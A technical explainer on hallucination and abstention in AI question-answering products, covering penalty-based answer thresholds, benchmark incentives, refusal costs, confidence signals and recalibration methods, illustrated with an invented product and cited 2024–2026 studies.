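| Tax deadlines | 19 | 95% |
| Drug doses | 99 | 99% |

High thresholds are hard to justify with test data. To show with 95% confidence that a group of answers is right more than 99% of the time, a team would need to grade about 300 of them and find no errors. The invented product's best group of answers is right 80% of the time, so the product shouldn't answer any dose questions from memory.

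General guidelines don't specify how large the penalty L for a wrong answer should be. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which fits any L above zero. They also point out that the type of error matters, since overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study.

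Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *UtilityBench*, a test of 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked which would have the worst consequences if answered badly, and which the mildest. From these choices they computed a severity score for each question and converted it to a penalty. On 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. A product team could rank its own topics this way. But comparisons give only an order, so someone still has to decide how many correct trivia answers offset one wrong answer about a drug dose.

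### The threshold applied to the test results

With L = 3, the invented product could follow any of four policies on its 1,000 questions.

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 640 | 360 | −440 |
| Follow the raw confidence | 800 | 580 | 220 | −80 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the corrected confidence | 500 | 400 | 100 | +100 |

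The raw confidences of 95% and 80% both exceed the 75% threshold, so the product answers 800 questions. Correcting them to the observed rates lowers 95% to 80% and 80% to 60%, so only the first group stays above the threshold. The model and its answers are the same in both cases, so the 180-point difference comes entirely from 300 answers that the product should have withheld.

The top group's accuracy has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the true expected score could be anywhere from about +30 to +170, rather than exactly +100. A rough choice of L is enough, because any penalty between 1.5 and 4 leads to the same decisions. At L = 1, the product would answer 800 questions and score +360 with corrected confidences, but answer all 1,000 and score +280 with raw ones. At L = 9, it would decline everything and score 0 with corrected confidences, but still answer the top group and score −500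 with raw ones.

A group can earn points overall even if one topic in it loses them. In the earlier example, half of the 100 tax answers in the top group were wrong. At L = 3, the tax answers lose 100 points, while the group's 400 general answers earn 200. Declining the tax questions would double the group's score from 100 to 200, even before the team sets a higher penalty for wrong tax answers.

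### Why accuracy-based tests reward guessing

A test that reports only accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Errors carry no penalty, so the threshold for answering is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". On such a test, the invented product scores 64% with 360 errors if it answers everything, and 40% with 100 errors under the policy that earned +100. A buyer who compares only accuracy will choose the version that answers everything.

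Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but developers often report only the share of correct answers.

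Lei and colleagues found a similar conflict between accuracy and usefulness in their test, where models should decline half the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. But GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, while Gemini declined 92%. Gemini scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that takes the penalties into account.

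### Open rubrics and the *Nature* experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For L = 1, developers might add that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With a closed rubric, the model gets the question without the scoring rule.

The experiment worded the rule as a reward for abstaining: 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). The last score equals −L, so the two wordings create the same incentive.

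Telling a model how its answers will be scored can greatly change how often it declines. With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the more cautious GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly. When both were told that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy without the rule came from declining questions rather than from having less knowledge.

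The main experiment tested whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. It used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and the four models listed in the table below, all released in 2025. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer; otherwise it returned "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment without a stated rule and with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. At a stated penalty of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead, because abstaining has no benefit there.

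The table gives average scores per question, first for the model alone and then with the consistency check.

| Model | No rule, L = 0 | No rule, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
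| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. With the rule stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including 3 and 9. Without it, all four scored below zero at those two penalties.

The difference between the first two columns is the error rate. The check cut Gemini's errors from 28% to 9% of questions and lowered its right answers by 10 percentage points, so it improves the score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. Without a stated rule, the answers don't depend on the penalty, so we can also calculate the scores at L = 3 from the same columns. With the check, Gemini's score would rise from about −0.13 to +0.34, and GPT-5's from −0.83 to about zero. Grok's and Claude's scores would stay negative.

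At L = 1, the check improved every score even when the rule was left out of the question, so penalizing errors is enough to make this method attractive. Stating the rule also makes it possible to measure accuracy fairly, because models then have the information they need to decide when to guess.

### Users don't state thresholds

Real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, but models behave as if they had one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an added option not to answer, and estimated the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. A developer can measure this threshold and compare it with the one the product needs.

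A developer who knows the product's purpose can also choose L for the users. However, there is good evidence that putting the threshold in the model's instructions works poorly. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the stated penalty rose, and their average scores turned negative. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that frontier models barely responded to penalties in the prompt.

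Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from that of the surrounding words, using 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the models' decisions barely depended on the threshold.

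Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the numerical threshold did. Asking for a brief reply cut abstention from 20% to 9%, while permitting abstention without giving a threshold raised it to 55%. A team that edits its instructions for style may therefore change how often the product declines to answer, and should remeasure the rate afterward.

Asking the model to judge the stakes isn't reliable either. Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. For three of the four, this worked worse than a simple hint that refusing was allowed.

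Applying the threshold in the product's own code is safer. The model produces an answer, a separate step estimates the probability that it is right, and the code shows the answer only if that probability exceeds t. Moon tried this with corrected confidences, and the share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line. At 75%, the difference was too small to tell which was better.

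In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. With this component, the model answered 31% of trivia questions, up from 20% with a filter based on its own corrected confidence, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%.

Neither approach worked reliably on a different set of questions. On a second dataset, Terven and colleagues' component scored worse than declining every question would have. Moon's method also did worse than that at the 75% threshold, when the corrections came from general trivia and the test questions included many obscure facts. Developers should therefore correct the confidences with data from their product's own users.

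### What declining costs

Declining has a drawback too, because some of the withheld answers would have been correct. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, which is the share of questions a system answers. The invented product is right 64% of the time at full coverage, 72.5% at 80% coverage and 80% at 50% coverage. The policy that earned +100 declines 500 questions, nearly half of which (240) the product would have answered correctly.

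*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it answered but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

The basic threshold formula treats a refusal as free, but a user who gets no answer may call customer support or leave. Lei and colleagues add a price C for each unnecessary refusal. Answering an answerable question then pays when p − L(1 − p) is at least −C, which gives

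t = (L − C)/(1 + L).

With L = 3 and C = 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. If all 1,000 questions are answerable, the invented product now does best by answering the top two groups, which scores 580 − 660 − 200 = −280, against −400 for answering only the top group and −440 for answering everything. If a refusal is penalized as much as an error, the threshold is zero and declining never scores better than answering.

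Users seem to dislike refusals. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people each rate 18 AI responses, which included right answers, wrong answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Giving a reason for the refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Refusals did not increase trust in the system either, as people rated its answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

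These results show how satisfied participants were, not how useful the answers were. The researchers chose the questions, so a wrong answer presumably did participants little harm, whereas someone who acts on a wrong tax deadline has to pay the fine. But a team that tunes its product on satisfaction ratings should expect the tuning to encourage confident errors.

There is less evidence that refusals drive users away. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, predicted that people would soon abandon a chatbot that declined 30% of their questions, according to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. A developer can test this prediction by giving different groups of users different thresholds for answering and comparing how many return.

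### What a second answer costs

The consistency check more than doubles the computation because it needs two answers and a comparison. The whole *Nature* experiment cost $2,778.56. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the guide to its code, lists the cost by model, from $154 for Claude Opus 4.5 to $950 for Grok 4. Each model went through the questions five times, once without a rule and once for each penalty, so a checked answer cost about 0.7 to 4.4 cents.

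For Gemini the figure was 3.8 cents, at least half of it for the second answer and the comparison. The check prevented 19 errors per 100 questions, so each prevented error cost about 10 cents. The check also lost roughly one right answer for every two errors it prevented. This is cheap if a typical error leads to a support call, but perhaps too expensive for a free quiz app. The team can also limit the check to topics with a high penalty, or use one of the cheaper confidence signals that the next section compares.

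### Alternatives to a flat refusal

When a model's confidence is too low for a full answer, the product can still offer something useful, even if it declines to answer. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found brief refusals more frustrating than ones that gave information or redirected them.

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday may still know the season, which it can give as a partial answer. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". Suppose a wrong answer loses L points, declining scores 0, and a right partial answer earns v points instead of 1. Giving a partial answer that has probability p of being right improves the expected score when p exceeds L/(v + L). With L = 3 and v = 0.5, the threshold is 86%. A season that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.15 points on average, while an exact date that is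 20% likely to be right loses 2.2. A partial answer needs higher confidence than a full one because it earns fewer points when right. It is also no use to someone who has to enter an exact date in a form.

**Hedged answers.** The product can give its best guess with a warning and let the user decide whether to rely on it. In the invented product's middle group, 60% of answers are right, so at L = 3 each answer loses 0.6 points on average. If users still accept every right answer, these answers become worth giving when the warning stops users from acting on more than half of the wrong ones. That may be optimistic. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced users' reliance on the model, so users presumably rejected some right answers as well. In another study they cite, users accepted an AI persona's invented answers more than half the time. Hedging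 suits questions that users can easily check and is riskier for others.

A search tool may find answers that a model doesn't know. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without Wikipedia search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%, and it doubled the computation used per correct response. If failing to answer an answerable question correctly counts the same as failing to decline an unanswerable one, search helps overall unless about two thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable.

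When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while it became steadily less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Limiting the number of searches therefore saves money and prevents some errors. The model did worst on ambiguous questions. For these, the product should ask the user what they mean, because searching for "the capital of Georgia", for example, won't show whether they mean the country or the US state.

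Answers found by search should have to pass the same threshold. If the invented product searched for answers to the 500 questions it declined and got 85% of them right, it would gain 200 points at L = 3, before any deduction for the search itself. If it got only 70% right, it would lose 100 points.

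## Choosing a confidence signal and correcting it

The threshold rule needs a probability for each answer, but few models supply one that developers can use as is. Developers first need to find a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, then correct its values against graded test questions. The choice of signal matters more, because most corrections can fix calibration but can't improve how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

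The costs in the table assume a question of 200 tokens and a reply of 600, including the model's reasoning. The answer itself costs 3.2 cents at the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, which are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

| Signal | Extra cost per answer | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | Probabilities from the provider, or an open-weight model | High for any answer the reasoning has already settled |
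| Verbalized confidence | About 0.1 cents | Any interface | Nearly always high |
| Agreement with ten further answers | About 32 cents, plus the comparison | Any interface | Repeated mistakes look certain |
| Length of the reasoning | None | A token count | Scale changes with the model and the task |
| Probe | Close to none | The model's internal state | Poor results on unfamiliar questions |
| Separate classifier | One run of a second model | The text of the question and answer | Poor results on unfamiliar questions |

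### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Canberra" takes two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 98%, the answer has a probability of 88%.

The probability a model assigns to an answer's tokens is the probability of that particular wording, which isn't the same as the probability of being right. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" give the same answer but split the probability between them, and each extra token can only lower a wording's probability. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, instead of adding them up, removes part of this penalty for length. But Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, found that the sum always worked at least as well.

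Another method, P(True), avoids the problem of wording. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". This requires a second, short call. Kadavath and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 and also found that token probabilities were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, two papers from 2023 found this kind of self-checking less effective than comparing several answers.

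Answer probability is harder to interpret in reasoning models. Their reasoning has usually named the answer before they write it, so the probability mostly shows that the model is copying its own conclusion. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated this effect by running the open model Qwen3 with and without reasoning on the same weights. In a formula that combined six signals, a high answer probability counted in favor of the 8-billion-parameter version's answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. The 32-billion version showed no such reversal, so a developer can't know without testing whether a high probability should count for or against an answer.

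### Asking the model for its confidence

Verbalized confidence works with every interface. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the question and the model's full response, and the model replies with a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). A developer can also ask for the number in the same reply as the answer, which is cheaper.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence scores written by models trained on human feedback could be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, though still overconfident, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

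The usual failure is that the numbers hardly vary. The same paper cites tests in which models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions and found average ECEs of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.44. Asking three times and averaging the numbers barely helped, with ECEs of 0.28, 0.36 and 0.42. If a product reports 95% confidence in every answer, relabelling can't help, for the same reason it couldn't help Ana's forecasts.

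These models are all small, and larger ones may do better. The stronger models in *ConfidenceBench* at least tended to state 25% confidence when they had to guess among four options.

If token probabilities are available, a developer can get finer-grained confidence scores from the same question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 9 on which each digit stands for the middle of a ten-point range, so 9 means 95%. The developer averages these values over all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit, instead of using only the digit it writes. If the model gives "9" a probability of 70% and "6" a probability of 30%, the confidence is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 65% = 86%. If it gives "9" a probability of 99%, the confidence is nearly 95%, although the model would probably write "9" in both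 cases.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer every time than when its answers vary. A developer can therefore estimate confidence by asking the question several times and computing the share of answers that match the one the product will show. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives 20 samples as an example, while Althoubi used eight.

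Developers can match short answers as text, but they need a model to decide whether two longer answers mean the same thing. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 calls. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead used a single prompt that lists ten alternatives and asks how many agree with the main answer.

Semantic entropy is a refinement that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that Farquhar and colleagues made widely known with a paper in *Nature* in 2024. It groups the answers by meaning and computes

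entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers, or of their total probability, in group i. Suppose a model dates the opening of a bridge to 1932 in seven samples, to 1930 in two and to 1934 in one. The entropy is 0.80, on a scale that runs from 0 if all ten agree to 2.30 if all ten differ. The figure describes the question and not any particular answer, so it would be 0.80 whether the product showed 1932 or 1934. For this reason Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues doubt that it can directly decide whether to show a given response. The simple share of matching answers, 70% for 1932 and 10% for 1934, does distinguish them.

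Agreement between samples doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that drew 15 samples per question. Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that every sample repeated. Another study Althoubi cites found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because the data came from students' runs that didn't record the model version.

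Reasoning seems to make this worse. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match, and found that turning reasoning on raised the rate in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. On the open-ended mathematics sets, models with reasoning also produced only about half as many distinct answers. They were wrong less often, so voting among answers lost little overall. But when a model with reasoning is wrong, disagreement among its answers is less likely to reveal the error than it would be for a model without reasoning.

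### The length of the reasoning

Models tend to reason for longer before wrong answers, presumably because they reason for longer on hard questions. Providers that charge by the token report how many tokens each reply used, so a developer can measure the length of the reasoning even when its text is hidden.

*U-Space* (2026) compared the length of the reasoning behind right and wrong answers on four benchmarks. The median length was 1.33 to 4.79 times as great for wrong answers, but the two distributions overlapped so much that length alone is a poor guide to whether any single answer is right. The paper also found that lengthening the reasoning without adding information shifted some uncertainty estimates.

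How well length works as a confidence signal depends heavily on the type of question. In Althoubi's tests, its AUROC ran from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, where hard problems need many more steps, but only from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Its performance also dropped more than almost any other signal's when it was fitted on a mathematics set and applied to other benchmarks. A factual lookup doesn't take many steps, so the multiple-choice figures are probably the better guide for a question-answering product. Models also have their own typical lengths, so a new version or a different reasoning setting can make an old cutoff meaningless.

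Other confidence signals can turn out to measure mainly the length of the reasoning. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports a similar result for methods that discard reasoning with low token probabilities. In the reasoning it studied, much of what these methods detected was length. Before adopting an elaborate signal, a team should check that it outperforms a token count.

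### Probes and classifiers

While a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. A probe is a small formula that turns this list, h, into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The team learns the weights w and the constant b from graded answers. The formula takes almost no compute to run, but it requires the model's internal state, so in practice it works only with an open-weight model that the team runs itself. A separate classifier takes the question and answer as ordinary text input, so it works with any model, but the team has to run the classifier as a second model.

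Probes can detect information that the model doesn't state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where the AUROC of the models' stated confidence was close to chance.

Both need many graded answers, and both can overfit to their training questions. On a second dataset, Terven and colleagues' component, described in the previous section, did worse than declining every question would have. A classifier that Damani and colleagues trained had an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on others.

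### What commercial interfaces expose

Token probabilities have become hard to get from the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove requests for them whenever the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, but a team would have to test whether the probabilities are useful enough to justify the loss of accuracy. Even with reasoning off, the probabilities may sometimes be missing. The user report *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes an earlier case in which they came back empty when the developer also required a fixed output format.

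Google added logprobs to its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but later withdrew them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests that used to work had started to return an error.

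Anthropic offers an interface that lets code written for OpenAI's models call Claude, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists token probabilities among the fields the interface ignores. Most unsupported fields cause no error, so a developer has to check that the response includes the probabilities. The interface also returns only one answer per request, so collecting ten samples takes ten calls.

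A team that uses one of these models can therefore rely only on verbalized confidence, agreement between sampled answers, length and its own classifier. Developers also have less control over sampling, because OpenAI's reasoning models no longer accept a temperature setting, which developers used to raise to get more varied answers. Open-weight models offer all the signals.

### How the signals compare

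Developers can choose from many confidence signals. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27, of which 13 rely on agreement, 10 on token probabilities and 4 on stated confidence.

Althoubi's comparison, among the broadest, covers twelve signals, eight open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems, with eight answers to each problem. Agreement among the answers was the strongest single signal. For Qwen3, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 on the mathematics set used for fitting and 0.81 to 0.89 on the others. Entropy over the eight answers also did well everywhere, with an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, whereas the AUROC of entropy over an answer's tokens ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks within a single model.

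Combining signals helped little. A formula fitted to six of them beat agreement alone by an average of 0.012 across five benchmarks, including the one used for fitting, but had no advantage on the other four. Using confidence to weight the votes among the eight answers didn't help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote.

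It is less clear that agreement is worth its cost for short factual answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested a 2023 Gemini Pro model on trivia questions and found that token probabilities did about as well as agreement with ten further samples. On puzzles with longer answers, agreement did much better. With a target of at most 10% wrong answers, both signals let through about 8%, but the model had to decline 22% of questions with token probabilities and 12% with agreement. Ilia and Aziz found that Llama 8B's verbalized confidence ranked first on ordinary trivia when people graded the answers. Verbalized confidence costs 0.1 cents, compared with more than 32 cents for agreement, so a team has good reason to try it first and pay for agreement only if agreement separates the product's own right and wrong answers noticeably better.

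Results from multiple-choice tests can make a signal look worse than it is. Lucky guesses count as right answers, and no signal can tell them from unlucky ones. Althoubi works out the resulting ceiling. If a model has accuracy a, a blind guess succeeds with probability c, and the model knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, the AUROC can't exceed

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. Assuming it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, it got about 18% right without guessing, and the highest AUROC a confidence signal could be expected to reach was 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is mediocre but much closer to that ceiling than to a perfect score of 1.

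### What search results do to confidence

Search can make answers far more accurate, which reduces overconfidence even if stated confidence stays the same. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested models on assigning scientific claims to the correct confidence category, and web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. If a product always stated 95% confidence, that rise would shrink the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 46 points to 6, but its confidence still wouldn't show which answers were wrong.

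Models' stated confidence is badly calibrated when the retrieved documents are poor. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three Wikipedia passages per question to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and asked the models to state their confidence. Average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method.

To find out why, they gave two of the models a passage with the right answer and two more passages of a chosen kind. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models chose one answer with about as much confidence as if there had been no conflict, and ECE rose by 32% for one model and 35% for the other. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident, as though any additional text were evidence. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the extra passages, and real search results may contradict each other less clearly.

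Liu and colleagues measured only verbalized confidence, but the other signals probably share the weakness. If a search finds an outdated page with last year's tax deadline, a model that copies the date will give the date's tokens a high probability. Ten answers sampled from the same page will agree on the wrong date, so a team that relies on agreement should repeat the search for each sample, preferably with different wording. Reading several documents also lengthens the reasoning, even when the question is easy. A probe trained on answers from memory will be applied to internal states unlike those in its training data.

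One remedy is to ask the model whether the information so far is enough to show that its answer is the only correct one, as *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* does. The method was designed for conversations in which clues arrive gradually, but the same question can be asked about retrieved documents. It can reveal that a page is inconclusive, but not that it is wrong. To detect a wrong page, the product needs facts about the source, such as its date and publisher. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model should rely on its own knowledge when passages conflict, which is sensible for settled facts but wrong for a deadline that changed after training.

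Answers from memory and answers from search should at least have separate reliability diagrams and separate corrections.

### Correcting the numbers

Recalibration replaces each raw confidence with one fitted to the results of the graded test. It needs no access to the model and adds no cost per answer. The simplest version is a lookup table. For the invented product, the table changes 95% to 80%, 80% to 60%, and 60% to 30%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.194 and leaves AUROC at 0.71.

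A signal that takes many values needs a formula instead of a table. The usual formulas use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and infinite at 100%, so the team has to cap a stated confidence of 100%, for instance at 99%.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each confidence by a single number T, which the team picks to give the best log score on the test questions. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. For the invented product, the best T is about 2.4, which turns 95%, 80% and 60% into 77%, 64% and 54%. The top two levels are now roughly right, but answers at the lowest level are right only 30% of the time, so their confidence is still 24 points too high. No T could fix this, because temperature scaling never moves a confidence across 50%.

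Platt scaling also shifts the log-odds by a constant:

corrected log-odds = A × raw log-odds + B.

With A = 0.82 and B = −0.95, the three levels become 81%, 55% and 35%. The same formula can also convert a raw score that isn't a probability, such as a token count or an entropy, into a probability.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the signal rises. It starts from the observed accuracy at each level. When a higher level did worse than the one below it, the method merges the two. If 100 answers at 85% were right 70% of the time and 100 answers at 90% were right 60% of the time, it would correct both to 65%. In the invented product, accuracy never falls as the signal rises, so isotonic regression gives the same result as the lookup table.

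| Correction | 95% becomes | 80% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 60% | 0.195 | 0.235 |
| Temperature scaling | 77% | 64% | 54% | 0.073 | 0.207 |
| Platt scaling | 81% | 55% | 35% | 0.032 | 0.195 |
| Isotonic regression | 80% | 60% | 30% | 0 | 0.194 |

These scores come from the same 1,000 questions used to fit the corrections, so they make the more flexible methods look better than they are. On 1,000 new questions of the same kind, the isotonic correction would show an ECE of about 0.03 from chance alone. Isotonic regression will also fit the noise in a level with only 20 answers, so Platt scaling is usually the safer choice with a few hundred graded answers.

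Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive A keep the answers in the same order, so they don't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties.

A team that changes models should expect to fit the correction again, even if the signal still works. Althoubi fitted formulas that turn six signals into a confidence score on one family of models, then applied them to other families. The ranking mostly held up, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86 in five of six cases, but calibration held up much less well. A formula fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.34 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.10 for the formula fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

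### Correcting by topic

In the earlier tax example, relabelling every 95% answer as 80% would be wrong for both kinds of question. With separate corrections, the general answers get 87.5% and the tax answers 50%.

This does change the order of the answers, since tax answers now rank below the middle group's 60%. AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.76 and the Brier score falls from 0.194 to 0.183. The improvement comes from using the topic, which the raw confidence did not account for. A team can use anything else it knows about a question in the same way, such as its language or whether the answer came from search.

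Small topics need caution. If a topic has n graded answers at some confidence level, of which r were right, and accuracy at that level is a over all topics, a common compromise is

corrected confidence = (r + m × a)/(n + m),

where m sets how much evidence a topic needs before its own record dominates. With m = 20 and a = 80%, a topic with 5 right out of 10 gets 70%, while tax, with 50 out of 100, gets 55%.

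### Conformal abstention

Recalibration gives the best estimate of each answer's chance of being right, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate on future questions. Conformal methods provide that guarantee across many questions, though not for individual answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use them to decide when a model should abstain from answering.

The team first chooses the largest acceptable error rate, α. It takes n graded questions, each with a confidence score for the product's answer. For any cutoff λ, let W(λ) be the number of wrong answers whose score is at least λ. The team then picks the lowest cutoff for which this condition holds there and at every higher cutoff:

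(W(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The product answers new questions that score at least λ and declines the rest. On average, it answers at most a fraction α of all questions wrongly. This holds for any model and any score, however badly calibrated, though a poor score makes the product decline more often.

With α = 15%, the invented product can make at most 149 errors on its 1,000 test questions. It makes 100 errors if it answers only at 95% confidence and 220 if it also answers at 80%, so the cutoff is 95% and it answers 500 questions. With α = 10%, the limit is 99 errors. The 95% group alone has 100, so the product has to decline every question. A finer-grained score would avoid this because the cutoff could fall within that group.

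The guarantee applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the product declines, so it doesn't limit the share of given answers that are wrong. At α = 15%, the invented product answers 10% of all questions incorrectly, but 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. A product that answered one question in ten and got every one wrong would satisfy α = 10%. A developer who cares about the reliability of the answers users see should separately measure the share of those answers that are wrong.

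The guarantee also holds only on average over possible test sets, and a team has just one, which may have produced unusually few errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold for, say, 95% of test sets. If a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 test questions, a stricter version can guarantee an error rate of at most about 12%, rather than 10%. These guarantees cover only the errors the grader finds. On long answers, the researchers' automated grader made 4 mistakes in 100 hand-checked cases, so the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one.

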